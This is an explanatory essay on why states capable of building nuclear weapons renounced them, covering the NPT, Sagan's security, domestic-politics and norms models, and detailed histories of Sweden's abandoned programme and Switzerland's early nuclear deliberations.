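# Why states gave up the bomb without being bought or forced, and whether AI restraint could arise the same way

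## The question: why states able to build the bomb did not

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in 1945. The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had tested theirs by 1964, and Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea armed themselves later. These nine states held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a yearbook summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. South Africa built six weapons and then destroyed them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and gave them up.

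In the early 1960s officials expected far more states to acquire nuclear weapons than have done so. President John F. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads work on nuclear weapons at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that Kennedy drew on a secret study in which his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, listed eight states that might acquire weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China, Israel, India and South Africa did build them, the last two later than McNamara had thought, but Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did.

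Most of the states that held back had the means to build the bomb. The political scientist Scott Sagan reported in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) that fifty-seven states were running or building power or research reactors, and that about thirty had the industry and scientific expertise to make nuclear weapons on a crash basis. Even if all nine of today's nuclear-armed states are among the thirty, about twenty had a latent capability (the materials, plants and expertise to build a bomb fairly quickly) and no bomb. That number somewhat overstates the puzzle, because many capable governments never wanted the weapon and so had nothing to give up. Robichaud counts about a dozen countries that seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s on, and their decisions most need explaining.

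### The treaty and the stages of renunciation

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968, came into force in 1970 and now has about 190 members. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the first five states to test meet that definition. Any other state must join as a non-nuclear-weapon state or stay out, as India, Israel and Pakistan have done.

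Non-nuclear members promise in Article II not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. In Article III they accept safeguards, through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The five nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to hand over weapons or help others to build them. Article IV preserves every member's right to civilian nuclear energy and commits members to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race, but sets no deadline.

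These terms leave members considerable freedom. As Robichaud points out, peaceful uses may include enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, so a state can honour the treaty and still be close to being able to build a weapon. Article X also lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a device in 2006. Iran may also withdraw. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* (2026) reported in October, some seven months after the United States and Israel began striking the country, that withdrawal was on the parliament's agenda. Members were still debating it in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Leaving would not in itself be a decision to build a weapon, and a state can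 still decide to build one while a member, though membership makes the attempt slower, riskier and easier to detect.

Renunciation means a state's decision to end or forgo a nuclear weapons option that it could realistically have pursued. Some governments study the matter, perhaps for years, but never order a weapon. Others start a programme and stop it. Ariel Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, distinguishes nuclear reversal, in which a government slows or abandons a programme it had begun, from restraint and from "nuclear hedging", in which it keeps the ability to build within reach. A government can hedge for a long time without admitting it, so not having a bomb is poor evidence that a state has renounced one.

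Signing the NPT and ratifying it are two further steps. Article IX makes signature subject to ratification, and for a state that ratifies after 1970, the treaty takes effect only on the day it deposits the document. Years can pass between signing and ratifying while engineers keep the ability to build a bomb. Anyone explaining a renunciation therefore has to say which event they are explaining. A scholar who dates the decision to the end of weapons research may find a different cause just before it than a scholar who dates it to ratification.

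### The two standard answers

Most officials and scholars have used security to explain both why states build the bomb and why they do not. In this view, states build it when they face a serious military threat that they cannot meet in any other way, and stay non-nuclear when they face no such threat. A threatened state that does not want the cost of its own arsenal can rely on a security guarantee, which is a nuclear-armed state's promise, formal or understood, to defend it. That promise can be hard to believe, because keeping it would risk retaliation on the protector's own cities. In 1959 Charles de Gaulle asked President Eisenhower whether future American presidents would accept the devastation of American cities to keep Berlin, Brussels and Paris free. A guarantee is stronger than an assurance, which is a lesser pledge such as a nuclear state's promise not to use its weapons against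 a state that has none.

The other standard answer is that outside powers induced or coerced the state to stop. An inducement is a benefit offered in return for restraint, such as reactors, aid or trade. Coercion is a threat of sanctions, abandonment or force. After India's test in 1974, Robichaud writes, exporters tightened controls on nuclear equipment, the United States repeated its guarantees to allies who would forgo the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its own alliance. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. In *The End of Inhibition?*, Bell et al. (2023) write that the United States persuaded and coerced allies and adversaries out of acquiring the weapon for seven decades, and argue that the foundations of that policy are now eroding. Levite also attributes restraint mostly to a political climate that the United States created.

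The same state can also make both guarantees and threats. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* examines West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969 and concludes that a guarantee may not be enough to stop an ally from seeking the bomb, and that the protector may also need to threaten military abandonment. A promise of protection that depends on the ally's behaviour is both an inducement and a form of coercion, but it will look like a simple security guarantee to anyone who sees only the alliance treaty.

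### Sagan's three models

Sagan thought the consensus that security explains states' nuclear choices was "dangerously inadequate". He compared it with two other explanations, one based on domestic politics and one on norms, and asked how well each fitted the history. He calls all three "models", using the word informally. They are useful for studying restraint because each suggests different events to look for before a state stops pursuing the bomb.

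On the security model, a state ends its weapons programme when a foreign threat fades, when its leaders judge that threat differently, or when an ally's protection makes a bomb unnecessary. The NPT helps by solving a collective action problem. Each state would like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but it will settle for a region with none if it can trust its neighbours to hold back too. South Africa is the usual example of the security model. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the country had armed itself against Soviet expansion and the Cuban troops in Angola, and that it could disarm because of a ceasefire in Angola, the agreement on Namibia's independence and the end of the Cold War.

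Sagan objects to how scholars collect such evidence. They start with a decision, work backwards to find the threat that "must" have appeared or vanished, and then support this explanation with statements by leaders, who have every reason to say they acted in the national interest.

The domestic politics model focuses on the people who gain from a weapons programme: the nuclear energy establishment, parts of the armed forces, and politicians whose party or voters want the bomb. They can cite a foreign threat to argue for building it, but whether they succeed depends on their domestic political strength. Sagan's best example is India. After China's test in 1964, the Indian government neither rushed to build a weapon nor consistently sought a security guarantee. It exploded a device ten years later, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's support had fallen to a low. The defence minister reportedly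 learned of the final decision ten days before the test. Gandhi's public support rose by a third in the month after it, though Sagan grants that nobody has firm evidence of her motives.

If domestic interests drive a programme, it should end after a political change inside the country, whether or not the threat changes. A new government can blame the old one for the policy, the programme's backers can lose power, or an outgoing government may not trust its successors with the weapons. Sagan reads South Africa this way too. Research on nuclear devices began there in 1971, and the prime minister approved their construction in 1974, a year before the Cuban intervention that de Klerk later cited. De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the weapons in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell, and his government burned the programme's records before it told the public about the programme.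 Sagan takes this as a strong sign that the government feared the weapons would pass to the African National Congress. But the dates do not rule out the security explanation, because the agreement on Namibia was reached in 1988, the year before de Klerk's request.

In the norms model, whether a state builds the bomb depends on what its leaders think a respectable modern state does. Sagan compares weapons with national airlines: a poor country may found one because its leaders believe a modern state has an airline, whether or not the routes pay. Nuclear weapons can also be a symbol of a modern state, but what they symbolize can change. In the 1960s a test admitted a state to the "nuclear club". By the 1990s, Sagan argues, the NPT had shifted prestige to treaty members, and testing had come to look irresponsible. If the model is right, a state should stop seeking the bomb when acquiring it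 no longer earns respect, and may hold back even when a new threat appears, since beliefs about proper conduct change slowly.

Sagan argues that the nonproliferation norm, the shared belief that it is illegitimate for states without nuclear weapons to acquire them, needed the backing of the most powerful states to spread, and that those states thought it served their interests. He compares it to moral opposition to the slave trade, which became an international rule with the help of British warships. This makes it harder to tell whether the norm led a state to renounce nuclear weapons, since the governments promoting the norm were often also pressuring states to forgo them.

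The models also give different weight to Article VI. If security drives the decision, it matters little to other states whether the nuclear powers keep their promise to disarm, because the threats they face stay the same. If domestic politics drives it, a broken promise gives an argument to those who want a bomb. If norms drive it, a broken promise damages the legitimacy on which the treaty rests. The 2026 NPT review conference closed on 22 May, the third in a row to end without a final document, and SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, called this a blow to the "grand bargain" between the nuclear powers and everyone else. His warning assumes that the bargain affects what non-nuclear states do, which a strict believer in the security model would deny.

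### France and Ukraine

Sagan's main evidence for the norms model is a contrast between France, which built the bomb in the 1950s, and Ukraine, which gave it up in the 1990s. The security explanation for France is that Soviet power was growing, the American guarantee was losing credibility, and the Suez crisis of 1956, when Moscow and Washington pressed Paris to withdraw its troops from Egypt, convinced France to build the bomb. But the French government had begun secret weapons research before Suez, in December 1954, and found money for a prototype in May 1955. Britain already had the bomb and had to leave Egypt as well. Sagan also points out that West Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Switzerland, Belgium, Norway and Sweden could all have built weapons, faced a similar Soviet threat and had similar reasons to doubt Washington, yet none of them built one.

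On his account, France differed from its neighbours because its leaders wanted to recover the rank of a great power after defeat, occupation and the loss of an empire. When a strategist sent de Gaulle a book on nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle replied that the only important question was "Will France remain France?" The evidence on timing is strong, but the comparison with the neighbours is weaker than it looks because it assumes they were all free to choose. Gerzhoy's work suggests that West Germany was not.

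Ukraine became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Its parliament voted in November 1994 to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, and the last weapons left in June 1996. Neither the threat from Russia nor domestic politics had clearly favoured disarmament. Several prominent scholars of the security school had argued that Ukraine needed the weapons against Russia. Public support for keeping an arsenal rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993, and Leonid Kuchma, who was prime minister and then president, came from the Soviet missile industry.

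Sagan attributes the difference to what the bomb had come to mean. In July 1990, when Ukraine was still a Soviet republic, its parliament promised never to maintain, produce or acquire nuclear weapons, as a way of asserting its independence from Moscow. Politicians who later wanted to keep the arsenal had to argue for breaking that promise. The most recent states to seek the bomb were North Korea, Iran and Iraq, and many Ukrainian officials concluded that giving up the weapons would do more for the country's standing than joining that group.

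Ukraine also received security assurances, and the United States paid to help move and destroy the weapons under the Nunn-Lugar programme, which funded disarmament in the former Soviet Union. The United States and its allies warned of severe economic consequences if Ukraine kept them. The analyst Sherman Garnett, whom Sagan cites, judged the assurances immensely important, and Robichaud describes the episode as a trade. Sagan replies that the treaty made the threats credible, because governments could agree on punishing a state that defied it, and made the money acceptable, because Ukrainians could see it as help in keeping an international commitment. Without the treaty, he thinks, the payments would have looked like a foreign government buying Ukraine's weapons, though he admits that nobody can be certain what Ukraine would have done. His argument shows that the norm helped inducement and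 coercion to work, not that it would have disarmed Ukraine without them.

Sagan concludes that the security model best explains the largest number of states that built weapons, but that no single model fits every case. He thinks restraint, like acquisition, has had different causes in different countries. Three other scholars offer more specific explanations of restraint that go beyond rewards and threats. Maria Rost Rublee attributes it to socialization, in which leaders come to follow international norms because their beliefs change, they feel social pressure, or they imitate others. Jacques Hymans focuses on a leader's national identity conception, an idea of what the nation stands for and how it ranks against others, and argues that few leaders have the kind that makes them want the bomb. Etel Solingen focuses on ruling coalitions in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994).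 She expects governments whose supporters gain from trade, foreign investment and good standing abroad to give up the nuclear option more readily than governments that rely on protected industries, state enterprises and nationalist movements.

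## Sweden from 1945 to 1970

Sweden is a good test of Maria Rost Rublee's account of socialization. It was a neutral democracy that worked for more than twenty years on the means to build nuclear weapons, then joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state. It also opened much of its record. In the late 1990s the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, which wanted to show the IAEA that all such work had ended, commissioned the historian Thomas Jonter to go through the defence research archives. In *Sweden and the Bomb*, Jonter (2001) used those papers to date the programme's steps, so we can check which of the proposed causes came early enough to matter.

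### A weapons option inside a civil programme

On 17 August 1945, eleven days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the supreme commander's representative asked the National Defence Research Institute (FOA in Swedish) to report what was known about the atomic bomb. In its first full study, in 1948, FOA estimated that making such weapons in Sweden would cost about 50 million kronor a year. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) recounts that FOA thought the prospects were bright because Swedish science was fairly advanced and the country had large deposits of low-grade uranium.

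In 1947 the government set up AB Atomenergi, a company under its control, to develop civil nuclear power. Under an agreement of December 1949, FOA took the weapons research, and the company took the reactors and the plant that would separate plutonium from their spent fuel. If parliament voted for a bomb, the civil programme would already have built much of what it required.

The engineers chose heavy-water reactors because they wanted to be independent of foreign suppliers. Such a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. Ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that a reactor that uses it needs enriched uranium, which Sweden did not make and which the United States exported only under strict controls. Heavy water absorbs far fewer, so the reactor can run on natural uranium, which Sweden could extract from its own shale. Some of the uranium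 turns into plutonium inside the reactor. An operator who wants plutonium for weapons takes the fuel out early, and a reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium chemically. The plan's weak point was the supply of heavy water. Sweden hoped to import it from Norway or make it at Ljungaverk in the north, but it never built the Ljungaverk plant.

FOA gave its 1953 study of bomb production to Sigvard Eklund, head of research at AB Atomenergi. In a 1985 series of articles, the journalist Christer Larsson took this as a sign that the military had secretly steered the civil programme. Jonter disagrees, and thinks FOA chose Eklund because Sweden had very few reactor experts. Torsten Magnusson, FOA's head of physics, finished a further study in November 1955 and concluded that Sweden could make a weapon of about 100 kilograms once it had the plutonium. Jonter therefore dates Sweden's latent capability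 to 1955, two years earlier than the political scientist Stephen Meyer did. He defines latent capability as the ability to start a programme yielding at least one weapon a year. Magnusson expected the weapons to take another eight to ten years, or perhaps two years less at full speed.

### The split in the governing party

Until 1954 only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed these plans. The air force commander, Bengt Nordenskiöld, had called publicly for a Swedish bomb in 1952, but the serious debate began when the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, did the same in a published defence plan two years later. Swedlund wanted the weapons mainly for use against an invading force, and also as a deterrent. The parties then had to take positions. By 1955 the Conservatives were in favour, the Liberals were sympathetic but uncommitted, and the Centre Party was undecided.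 The Social Democrats, who led the government, were divided.

Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first favoured acquiring the bomb. He had studied physics at university, read scientific papers on the subject and discussed them with physicists, including Niels Bohr. But the pacifist wing of his own party opposed any expansion of the armed forces. The Federation of Social Democratic Women, led by Inga Thorsson, belonged to that wing and became the strongest opponent of the bomb.

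When the party board first formally discussed the matter, in February 1956, Erlander proposed postponing the decision. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about producing the weapons, and that a Swedish decision to build them would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union and probably encourage other states to follow. The delay suited both camps, since opponents could keep campaigning and supporters could continue the technical preparations. Thorsson told the board that her federation would publicly oppose the bomb, and she and the cabinet minister Ulla Lindström left the meeting in protest. The board agreed to wait until 1958.

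Women led much of the opposition, and Alva Myrdal, a Social Democratic sociologist and diplomat, later ran the country's disarmament policy. Josefin Lind, who directs the Swedish branch of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, told a meeting in April 2026 that the programme would have succeeded if public opinion and the Social Democratic women had not persuaded the party to say no. Lind speaks as a campaigner in *Sweden's slippery slope* (2026), but her emphasis on the women's federation fits the record of the 1956 meeting. Erlander wanted to settle the matter quietly inside the party, but the federation had its own organisation and leaders willing to speak out. It is harder to say how far its members opposed the bomb as women and how far as pacifists.

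Opposition to the bomb spread well beyond the party to labour unions, churches, temperance societies and peace groups. In 1958 twenty-one well-known authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition that became the basis for the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons. The network sent academics and cultural figures to speak around the country, and barred communists from its platforms so that opponents could not use their presence to discredit it. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959. Östen Undén, the foreign minister, pressed for disarmament at the United Nations, where Sweden proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests in January 1957.

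Jonter cites polls in which 40 percent of the public supported a Swedish bomb in 1957, 36 percent opposed it and 24 percent were unsure. By 1965 support had fallen to 17 percent and opposition had risen to 69 percent, with 14 percent unsure. He gives neither the pollster nor the question, and people may answer differently if the question mentions an invasion or the price. Even so, a change in wording is unlikely to account for a 33-point rise in opposition. Interviewers for the *Referendum study 1957*, a survey built around that year's pension referendum, also asked voters about the atomic bomb, so researchers could start there to find the wording of at least one question from the period.

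The polls complicate Lind's claim. When the party board first postponed the decision, the public was probably still about evenly divided, so the pressure on Erlander came from inside his party. A large majority opposed the bomb only later. In *Atomic Bombast*, Cole (1996) argues that Swedish leaders helped to create this opposition by praising disarmament and neutrality for years while the weapons research went on, and were then afraid to defy it.

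### Protection research

By 1958 FOA's scientists were confident that Sweden could build a bomb. They drew up two research programmes, one for each way parliament might vote. The device programme would have produced a prototype weapon in 1966 and would have needed 395 staff and about 120 million kronor over the years 1959 to 1965. The protection programme covered defence against other countries' nuclear weapons and would have needed 283 staff and about 100 million kronor. FOA planned to produce plutonium under both, though under the protection programme it would not be weapons-grade.

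In July 1958 parliament approved the protection programme but did not decide whether to build a weapon. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed with the government that a decision would be premature. The Conservatives said they wanted tactical nuclear weapons, for use on the battlefield, but did not press for a final vote.

Erlander then moved the argument into a party committee, which he announced in December 1958 and chaired, with members from both camps. The committee finished at the end of 1959, and the party published its findings in 1960. It concluded that Sweden could wait until at least the mid-1960s, when international developments would show whether the country could be safe without nuclear arms. In the meantime it wanted broader research, because it believed nobody could draw a precise line between studying protection and studying design. It ruled out any research directly aimed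 at manufacture.

In May 1960 the government put a similar limit in its instructions to FOA, forbidding research meant to supply technical and economic information for making or testing nuclear weapons. That spring and summer, AB Atomenergi delivered the detailed plans for producing weapons-grade plutonium, including costs and staff numbers, that FOA had requested the previous September. Larsson argued in 1985 that a small group had deceived parliament and part of the government. Olof Forssberg, a defence ministry lawyer who investigated for the government in 1987, found that FOA had always kept to the rules. Jonter finds that FOA overstepped its instructions at least a couple of times between 1958 and 1962, but notes that parliament had never banned all preparation for nuclear weapons and that its defence committee had the right to see the secret papers.

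From the 1962/63 budget year, the ban no longer appeared in the instructions. Jonter says the reason is unknown. He suspects that the government needed design research to keep a real choice open and feared that parliament would refuse if asked. On his reading, "protection research" was largely a political label that let ministers escape criticism while the technical work continued. The 1958 vote therefore only postponed the decision, and scholars who treat it as Sweden's renunciation will look for causes several years too early.

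### How the option lapsed

A planning group working for the supreme commander made the fullest case for the bomb in February 1962. It proposed 100 tactical weapons, mostly for attack aircraft, and estimated that they would take 5 percent of the defence budget if Sweden built them between 1965 and 1975, or 2.7 percent on a slower schedule. It also recommended that Sweden stop all preparations and destroy the plants if governments agreed on an international ban. But the weapons plan depended on the civil reactor programme, which was running late, and the group now expected the first weapon in 1972 instead of 1966, the date expected four years earlier.

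The group wanted to get its plutonium from Marviken, a heavy-water reactor that AB Atomenergi planned near Norrköping. It soon became clear that Marviken would be much cheaper to run on enriched uranium from the United States, but buying American fuel meant giving the United States the right to inspect. Civil planners preferred the cheaper fuel. By the mid-1960s, light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and enriched uranium, were replacing the heavy-water type in other countries too. Sweden never put Marviken into operation.

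The armed forces were also becoming less united, though they did not give up the option. In 1965 the supreme commander said the nuclear question was a political matter and asked only for research funds. The same year his staff estimated that a programme of 100 weapons, based on a reactor built only to make plutonium, would cost 1,950 million kronor and produce its first weapon five and a half years after a decision. Senior officers also wanted to stockpile heavy water and uranium to shorten that time. FOA drew up a matching research plan and asked for 6 million kronor.

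The government refused the plan in its budget for 1966. It granted 3 million for other defence research, and parliament agreed. Jonter regards this as the point when Sweden in practice abandoned the bomb, because it could no longer make the preparations needed for a programme at reasonable cost and speed. AB Atomenergi dropped its plans for a reprocessing plant on the west coast, for which it had already bought land. Nuclear weapons work fell from 26.5 percent of FOA's research in 1965/66 to 20 percent two years later.

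Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August 1968 and ratified it in 1970. It still lacked a reprocessing plant and an adequate supply of heavy water. Larsson had claimed that by 1965 Sweden was only six months from a bomb, but Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, estimates that by 1968 it could have produced weapons within a few years. Cole also thinks Sweden was still capable of building weapons after it decided not to, and he calls its renunciation a moratorium.

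### Persuasion, conformity and identification

*Nonproliferation Norms* (Rublee 2009) examines decisions in Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. Rublee argues that a state's security environment alone does not explain restraint, because the movement against nuclear proliferation has created an international social environment that affects how leaders value the weapons. She distinguishes three outcomes that look the same from outside because the state builds no bomb in any of them.

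Rublee uses "persuasion" to mean a genuine change in what leaders want. In social conformity, their wishes stay the same, but they hold back to gain the social benefits of complying or to avoid the social penalties for defiance. In identification, they follow the example of another state or group that matters to them, out of desire or habit. In *Taking Stock of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Rublee uses the same division to explain why almost all members have complied with the NPT, with Japan as her case study.

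The three kinds of restraint are likely to last for different lengths of time. Leaders who have been persuaded are likely to hold back even when nobody is watching. Conforming leaders are likely to reconsider when the social penalties for having a bomb weaken, and leaders who identify with another country may change course when that country does. To tell the three apart, a historian has to find out what leaders wanted before and after they chose restraint, which is why private papers such as Erlander's diary are useful.

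Erlander is the best example of a leader who may have been persuaded. He first favoured the bomb, had begun to doubt it by 1957 and told Undén in 1961 that he opposed it. They then decided that Sweden should work for worldwide disarmament instead of adapting its defences to the weapons other countries built. Erlander hid his change of mind for years, even from other Social Democratic leaders, so he was not just telling people what they wanted to hear.

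The reason Erlander gave Undén, however, was that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable and other countries less secure. This is partly a judgement about military danger. Cole reports that Soviet officials had warned Sweden that there was no such thing as a "neutral" nuclear deterrent, and that Swedish leaders concluded that a bomb would make Sweden a more likely target in a war between East and West. A strict believer in the security model could accept all of this. Erlander's preferences changed, as persuasion requires, but the evidence does not show that a norm changed them.

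Social conformity explains the party's behavior better than the prime minister's. Erlander worried that the question of the bomb would split the Social Democrats, and his government avoided asking parliament for anything that might lead to an open fight. But this pressure came from party members and Swedish voters, whereas Rublee's framework is mainly concerned with pressure from international society. The two kinds of pressure overlapped, since Undén's work at the United Nations strongly influenced opinion at home.

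Sweden's clearest case of following another country's example was in its armed forces, which followed the United States, a nuclear power. When the Kennedy administration moved away from massive retaliation, the doctrine of answering an attack with large-scale nuclear strikes from the start, Swedish planners reconsidered how useful nuclear weapons would be to them. They followed American military thinking about the bomb's value in war, which is different from accepting that acquiring it was illegitimate.

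Joining the NPT also cannot have caused the decision, because the government stopped the preparations more than two years before it signed. The prospect of an agreement may have helped, though. In 1959 the party committee had tied its decision to international developments, and even the officers who wanted 100 weapons said in 1962 that a ban should end the programme. These conditions roughly fit the collective action problem that Sagan thinks the treaty solves, and people could set them without believing that the bomb was wrong.

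Sweden also helped make the rules that it later followed. It joined the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva in 1962, with Myrdal leading its disarmament work and FOA staff advising the delegation. In an article in Japanese, Jonter stresses how much political energy the government put into a legal framework against proliferation while it was giving up its own weapons. After the treaty, Sweden became what Bergenäs calls a "White Knight" of nonproliferation, together with countries such as Australia, Canada and Japan. The governing party had worked out its position in a domestic quarrel and then promoted it abroad, and promoting it made it harder to reverse. This differs from the usual meaning of socialization, in which a government learns a norm from others.

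### American supplies, American protection and the cost

In 2010 Jonter named four causes of Sweden's reversal: rising public opposition, tension between civil nuclear power and the wish to keep a weapons option, American policy, and stronger international nonproliferation norms. His 2019 account kept the first three, left out the norms and added Erlander's "skillful management". He finds it hard to imagine the reversal without it. Of these causes, American policy is the hardest to reconcile with the view that Sweden chose freely.

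By 1960 the United States had a firm policy of opposing a Swedish bomb, because it feared that if a peaceful democracy acquired one, many other countries would follow. According to Jonter, Washington applied pressure through the supplies it provided. The Ågesta reactor near Stockholm relied on 26 tons of American heavy water, and using it to make weapons would have violated a 1956 cooperation agreement. In the later 1950s Washington also let Sweden buy and manufacture American missile systems, which gave American leaders further leverage. Above all, it cut the price of enriched uranium at the end of the decade. Buyers had to promise not to use that uranium in weapons, and the light-water reactors that burned it were a poorer source of weapons-grade plutonium.

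Swedish officials suspected that the low price was meant to stop them. In January 1963 the FOA chemist Jan Rydberg raised this with Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg denied any political motive, but told him that the United States took an extremely negative view of a Swedish weapon. In 2001 Jonter left the question of intent open, but by 2019 he described the price cut as a measure against proliferation.

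The cheap fuel that the United States sold on condition of peaceful use was an inducement, but two facts limit how much it explains. The party board postponed the decision in 1956 and parliament did so in 1958, before Washington had settled its policy. The condition also covered only American uranium, so Sweden could still have built a separate reactor for plutonium, and its officers estimated the cost of one in 1965. American supplies made the weapons programme slower and more expensive, and the government could no longer present it as a by-product of civil power. The government could still have paid for the programme openly, but it did not want to.

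There is evidence that American protection made a Swedish bomb unnecessary, although the United States seems never to have offered that protection. A 1960 US National Security Council paper stated that the country should be prepared to help Sweden, as part of a NATO or United Nations response, if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone. Jonter finds no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government about this policy. Swedish commanders nevertheless seem to have noticed a change in American attitudes and concluded that the nuclear umbrella covered Sweden. Cole's *Sweden Without the Bomb* (1994) calls this "a most astonishing logic". *Nuclear Orphans*, an essay in American Affairs, credits "American promises" and domestic opposition for keeping Sweden non-nuclear, but the archival evidence does not support the claim about promises.

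A belief in protection can affect policy even if it is mistaken. According to Jonter, this belief made it easier for the armed forces and the Conservatives, who had wanted the bomb, to give it up. It does much less to explain the opposition of the Social Democratic women, who had other reasons, or Erlander's doubts, which began in 1957.

The cost of the weapons divided the armed forces, and it mattered most because each service could name the project it would lose. Army and navy officers feared that the air force would receive most of the nuclear money, while air force officers feared that the bomb would delay or shrink their new fighter aircraft programme. Cole thinks the cost was decisive for the government too, since Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and a nuclear arsenal at once. The planning group put the cost at only 5 percent of the defence budget,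 but its members wanted the weapons and had reason to keep the estimate low. They also expected to share facilities with the civil programme, which became steadily less realistic.

The dates suggest that the causes took effect at different times. In the middle and late 1950s the military command firmly supported the bomb, the Conservatives agreed, and the prime minister had been sympathetic. Opposition within the governing party was the main reason Sweden did not decide to build it then. After 1960 the expectation of American protection, cheaper fuel and rivalry between the services weakened the bomb's supporters, and by 1966 a government that no longer wanted the weapon could end the preparations with little opposition.

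### The debate since Sweden joined NATO

Sweden stayed outside military alliances until it joined NATO in 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Support for membership rose from 51 to 57 percent in polls taken in the weeks after the invasion. Open Nuclear Network's *Sweden's NATO accession* criticises the government for not holding a referendum on a step with such nuclear implications, although Swedes had voted on nuclear power in 1980, on joining the European Union in 1994 and on the euro in 2003.

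After joining NATO, Sweden also joined the Nuclear Planning Group, the body in which allies shape NATO's nuclear policy, according to the Warsaw research institute OSW (2026). In October 2025 Swedish Gripen fighters took part for the first time in an exercise in which conventional aircraft escort and protect allied aircraft on nuclear missions. Neither the United States nor France plans to station nuclear weapons in Sweden permanently, but neither rules out flying them over the country or temporarily basing nuclear-armed aircraft there. OSW regards a February 2026 statement by the Swedish defence minister as a departure from the country's long-standing anti-nuclear taboo.

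The public is less willing. In a Novus survey of January 2026, 55 percent opposed deploying American nuclear weapons in Sweden and 41 percent supported it. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 1957 and 1965, which were about a Swedish bomb, because a person can accept an ally's weapons and still reject national ones, or the reverse.

Lind told the April 2026 meeting that Sweden had begun to embrace the logic of nuclear deterrence after joining NATO. Others want to revive the earlier policy. A report by the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) covers the disarmament record of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, and presents a common Nordic strategy as a way to reduce nuclear risks in the region.

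These reports contain no evidence that the government intends to build a weapon, and Sweden remains in the NPT. American Affairs nevertheless lists Sweden and Finland among the European states most likely to reconsider if NATO weakened suddenly or the United States withdrew, since both have nuclear industries and see Russia as a real danger. If Cole is right that Sweden adopted a moratorium, a collapse of the alliance would be the moratorium's most severe test so far. In the 1960s, Swedish officers gave up the bomb partly because they believed Sweden was under an American nuclear umbrella, though nobody had promised them one. Sweden now has a formal guarantee, and its credibility directly affects whether the country has any reason to reconsider building a bomb.

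## Switzerland from 1945 to 1988

In the 1950s Switzerland, like Sweden, was a neutral democracy outside NATO whose officers wanted nuclear weapons and whose engineers hoped to develop their own reactors. But Swiss voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons in 1962 and, in 1963, a requirement that any decision to acquire them go to a referendum. The government still signed the NPT in 1969, so the Swiss decision cannot have come from a public majority against the bomb like the one that formed in Sweden.

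### The study commission and the 1958 declaration

On 15 August 1945 Colonel Hans Frick asked the defence minister, Karl Kobelt, for a prompt study of whether atomic weapons could help to defend the country. Kobelt called a conference in Bern on 5 November, which founded the Study Commission on Atomic Energy under the Zurich physicist Paul Scherrer, according to the Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb* (2019). Mauro Cerutti's *Neutralité et sécurité* (2012) shows from diplomatic papers that Kobelt instructed the commission in February 1946 to study military uses. Kobelt told parliament that the government planned no nuclear weapons. *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (1996), a report for the Swiss government by the military historian Jürg Stussi-Lauterburg, calls this a rather liberal reading of the secret instructions and adds that a franker answer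 would have brought irresistible pressure from abroad.

Interest grew after 1955, when officers' associations and the finance minister, Hans Streuli, argued for tactical nuclear weapons. A secret commission reported in May 1958 that without such weapons Switzerland would be a military vacuum in the middle of Europe and would tempt an attacker from the east. In the chapter on neutrality, Rudolf Bindschedler, the foreign ministry's chief lawyer, argued that a neutral state had the right to acquire nuclear weapons, and even the duty if it could not defend its territory effectively without them.

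That same month, opponents led by the Social Democratic politician Fritz Giovanoli set up a committee to campaign for a ban on the weapons. The theologian Karl Barth supported it, but thirty-five Social Democratic and trade union leaders publicly opposed it. Markus Feldmann, the justice minister, wanted the government to make the campaigners say whether they were for national defence at all. On 11 July the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member cabinet, declared that the army must have the most effective means of preserving the country's independence and protecting its neutrality, and that these included nuclear weapons. It told the military department to continue its studies.

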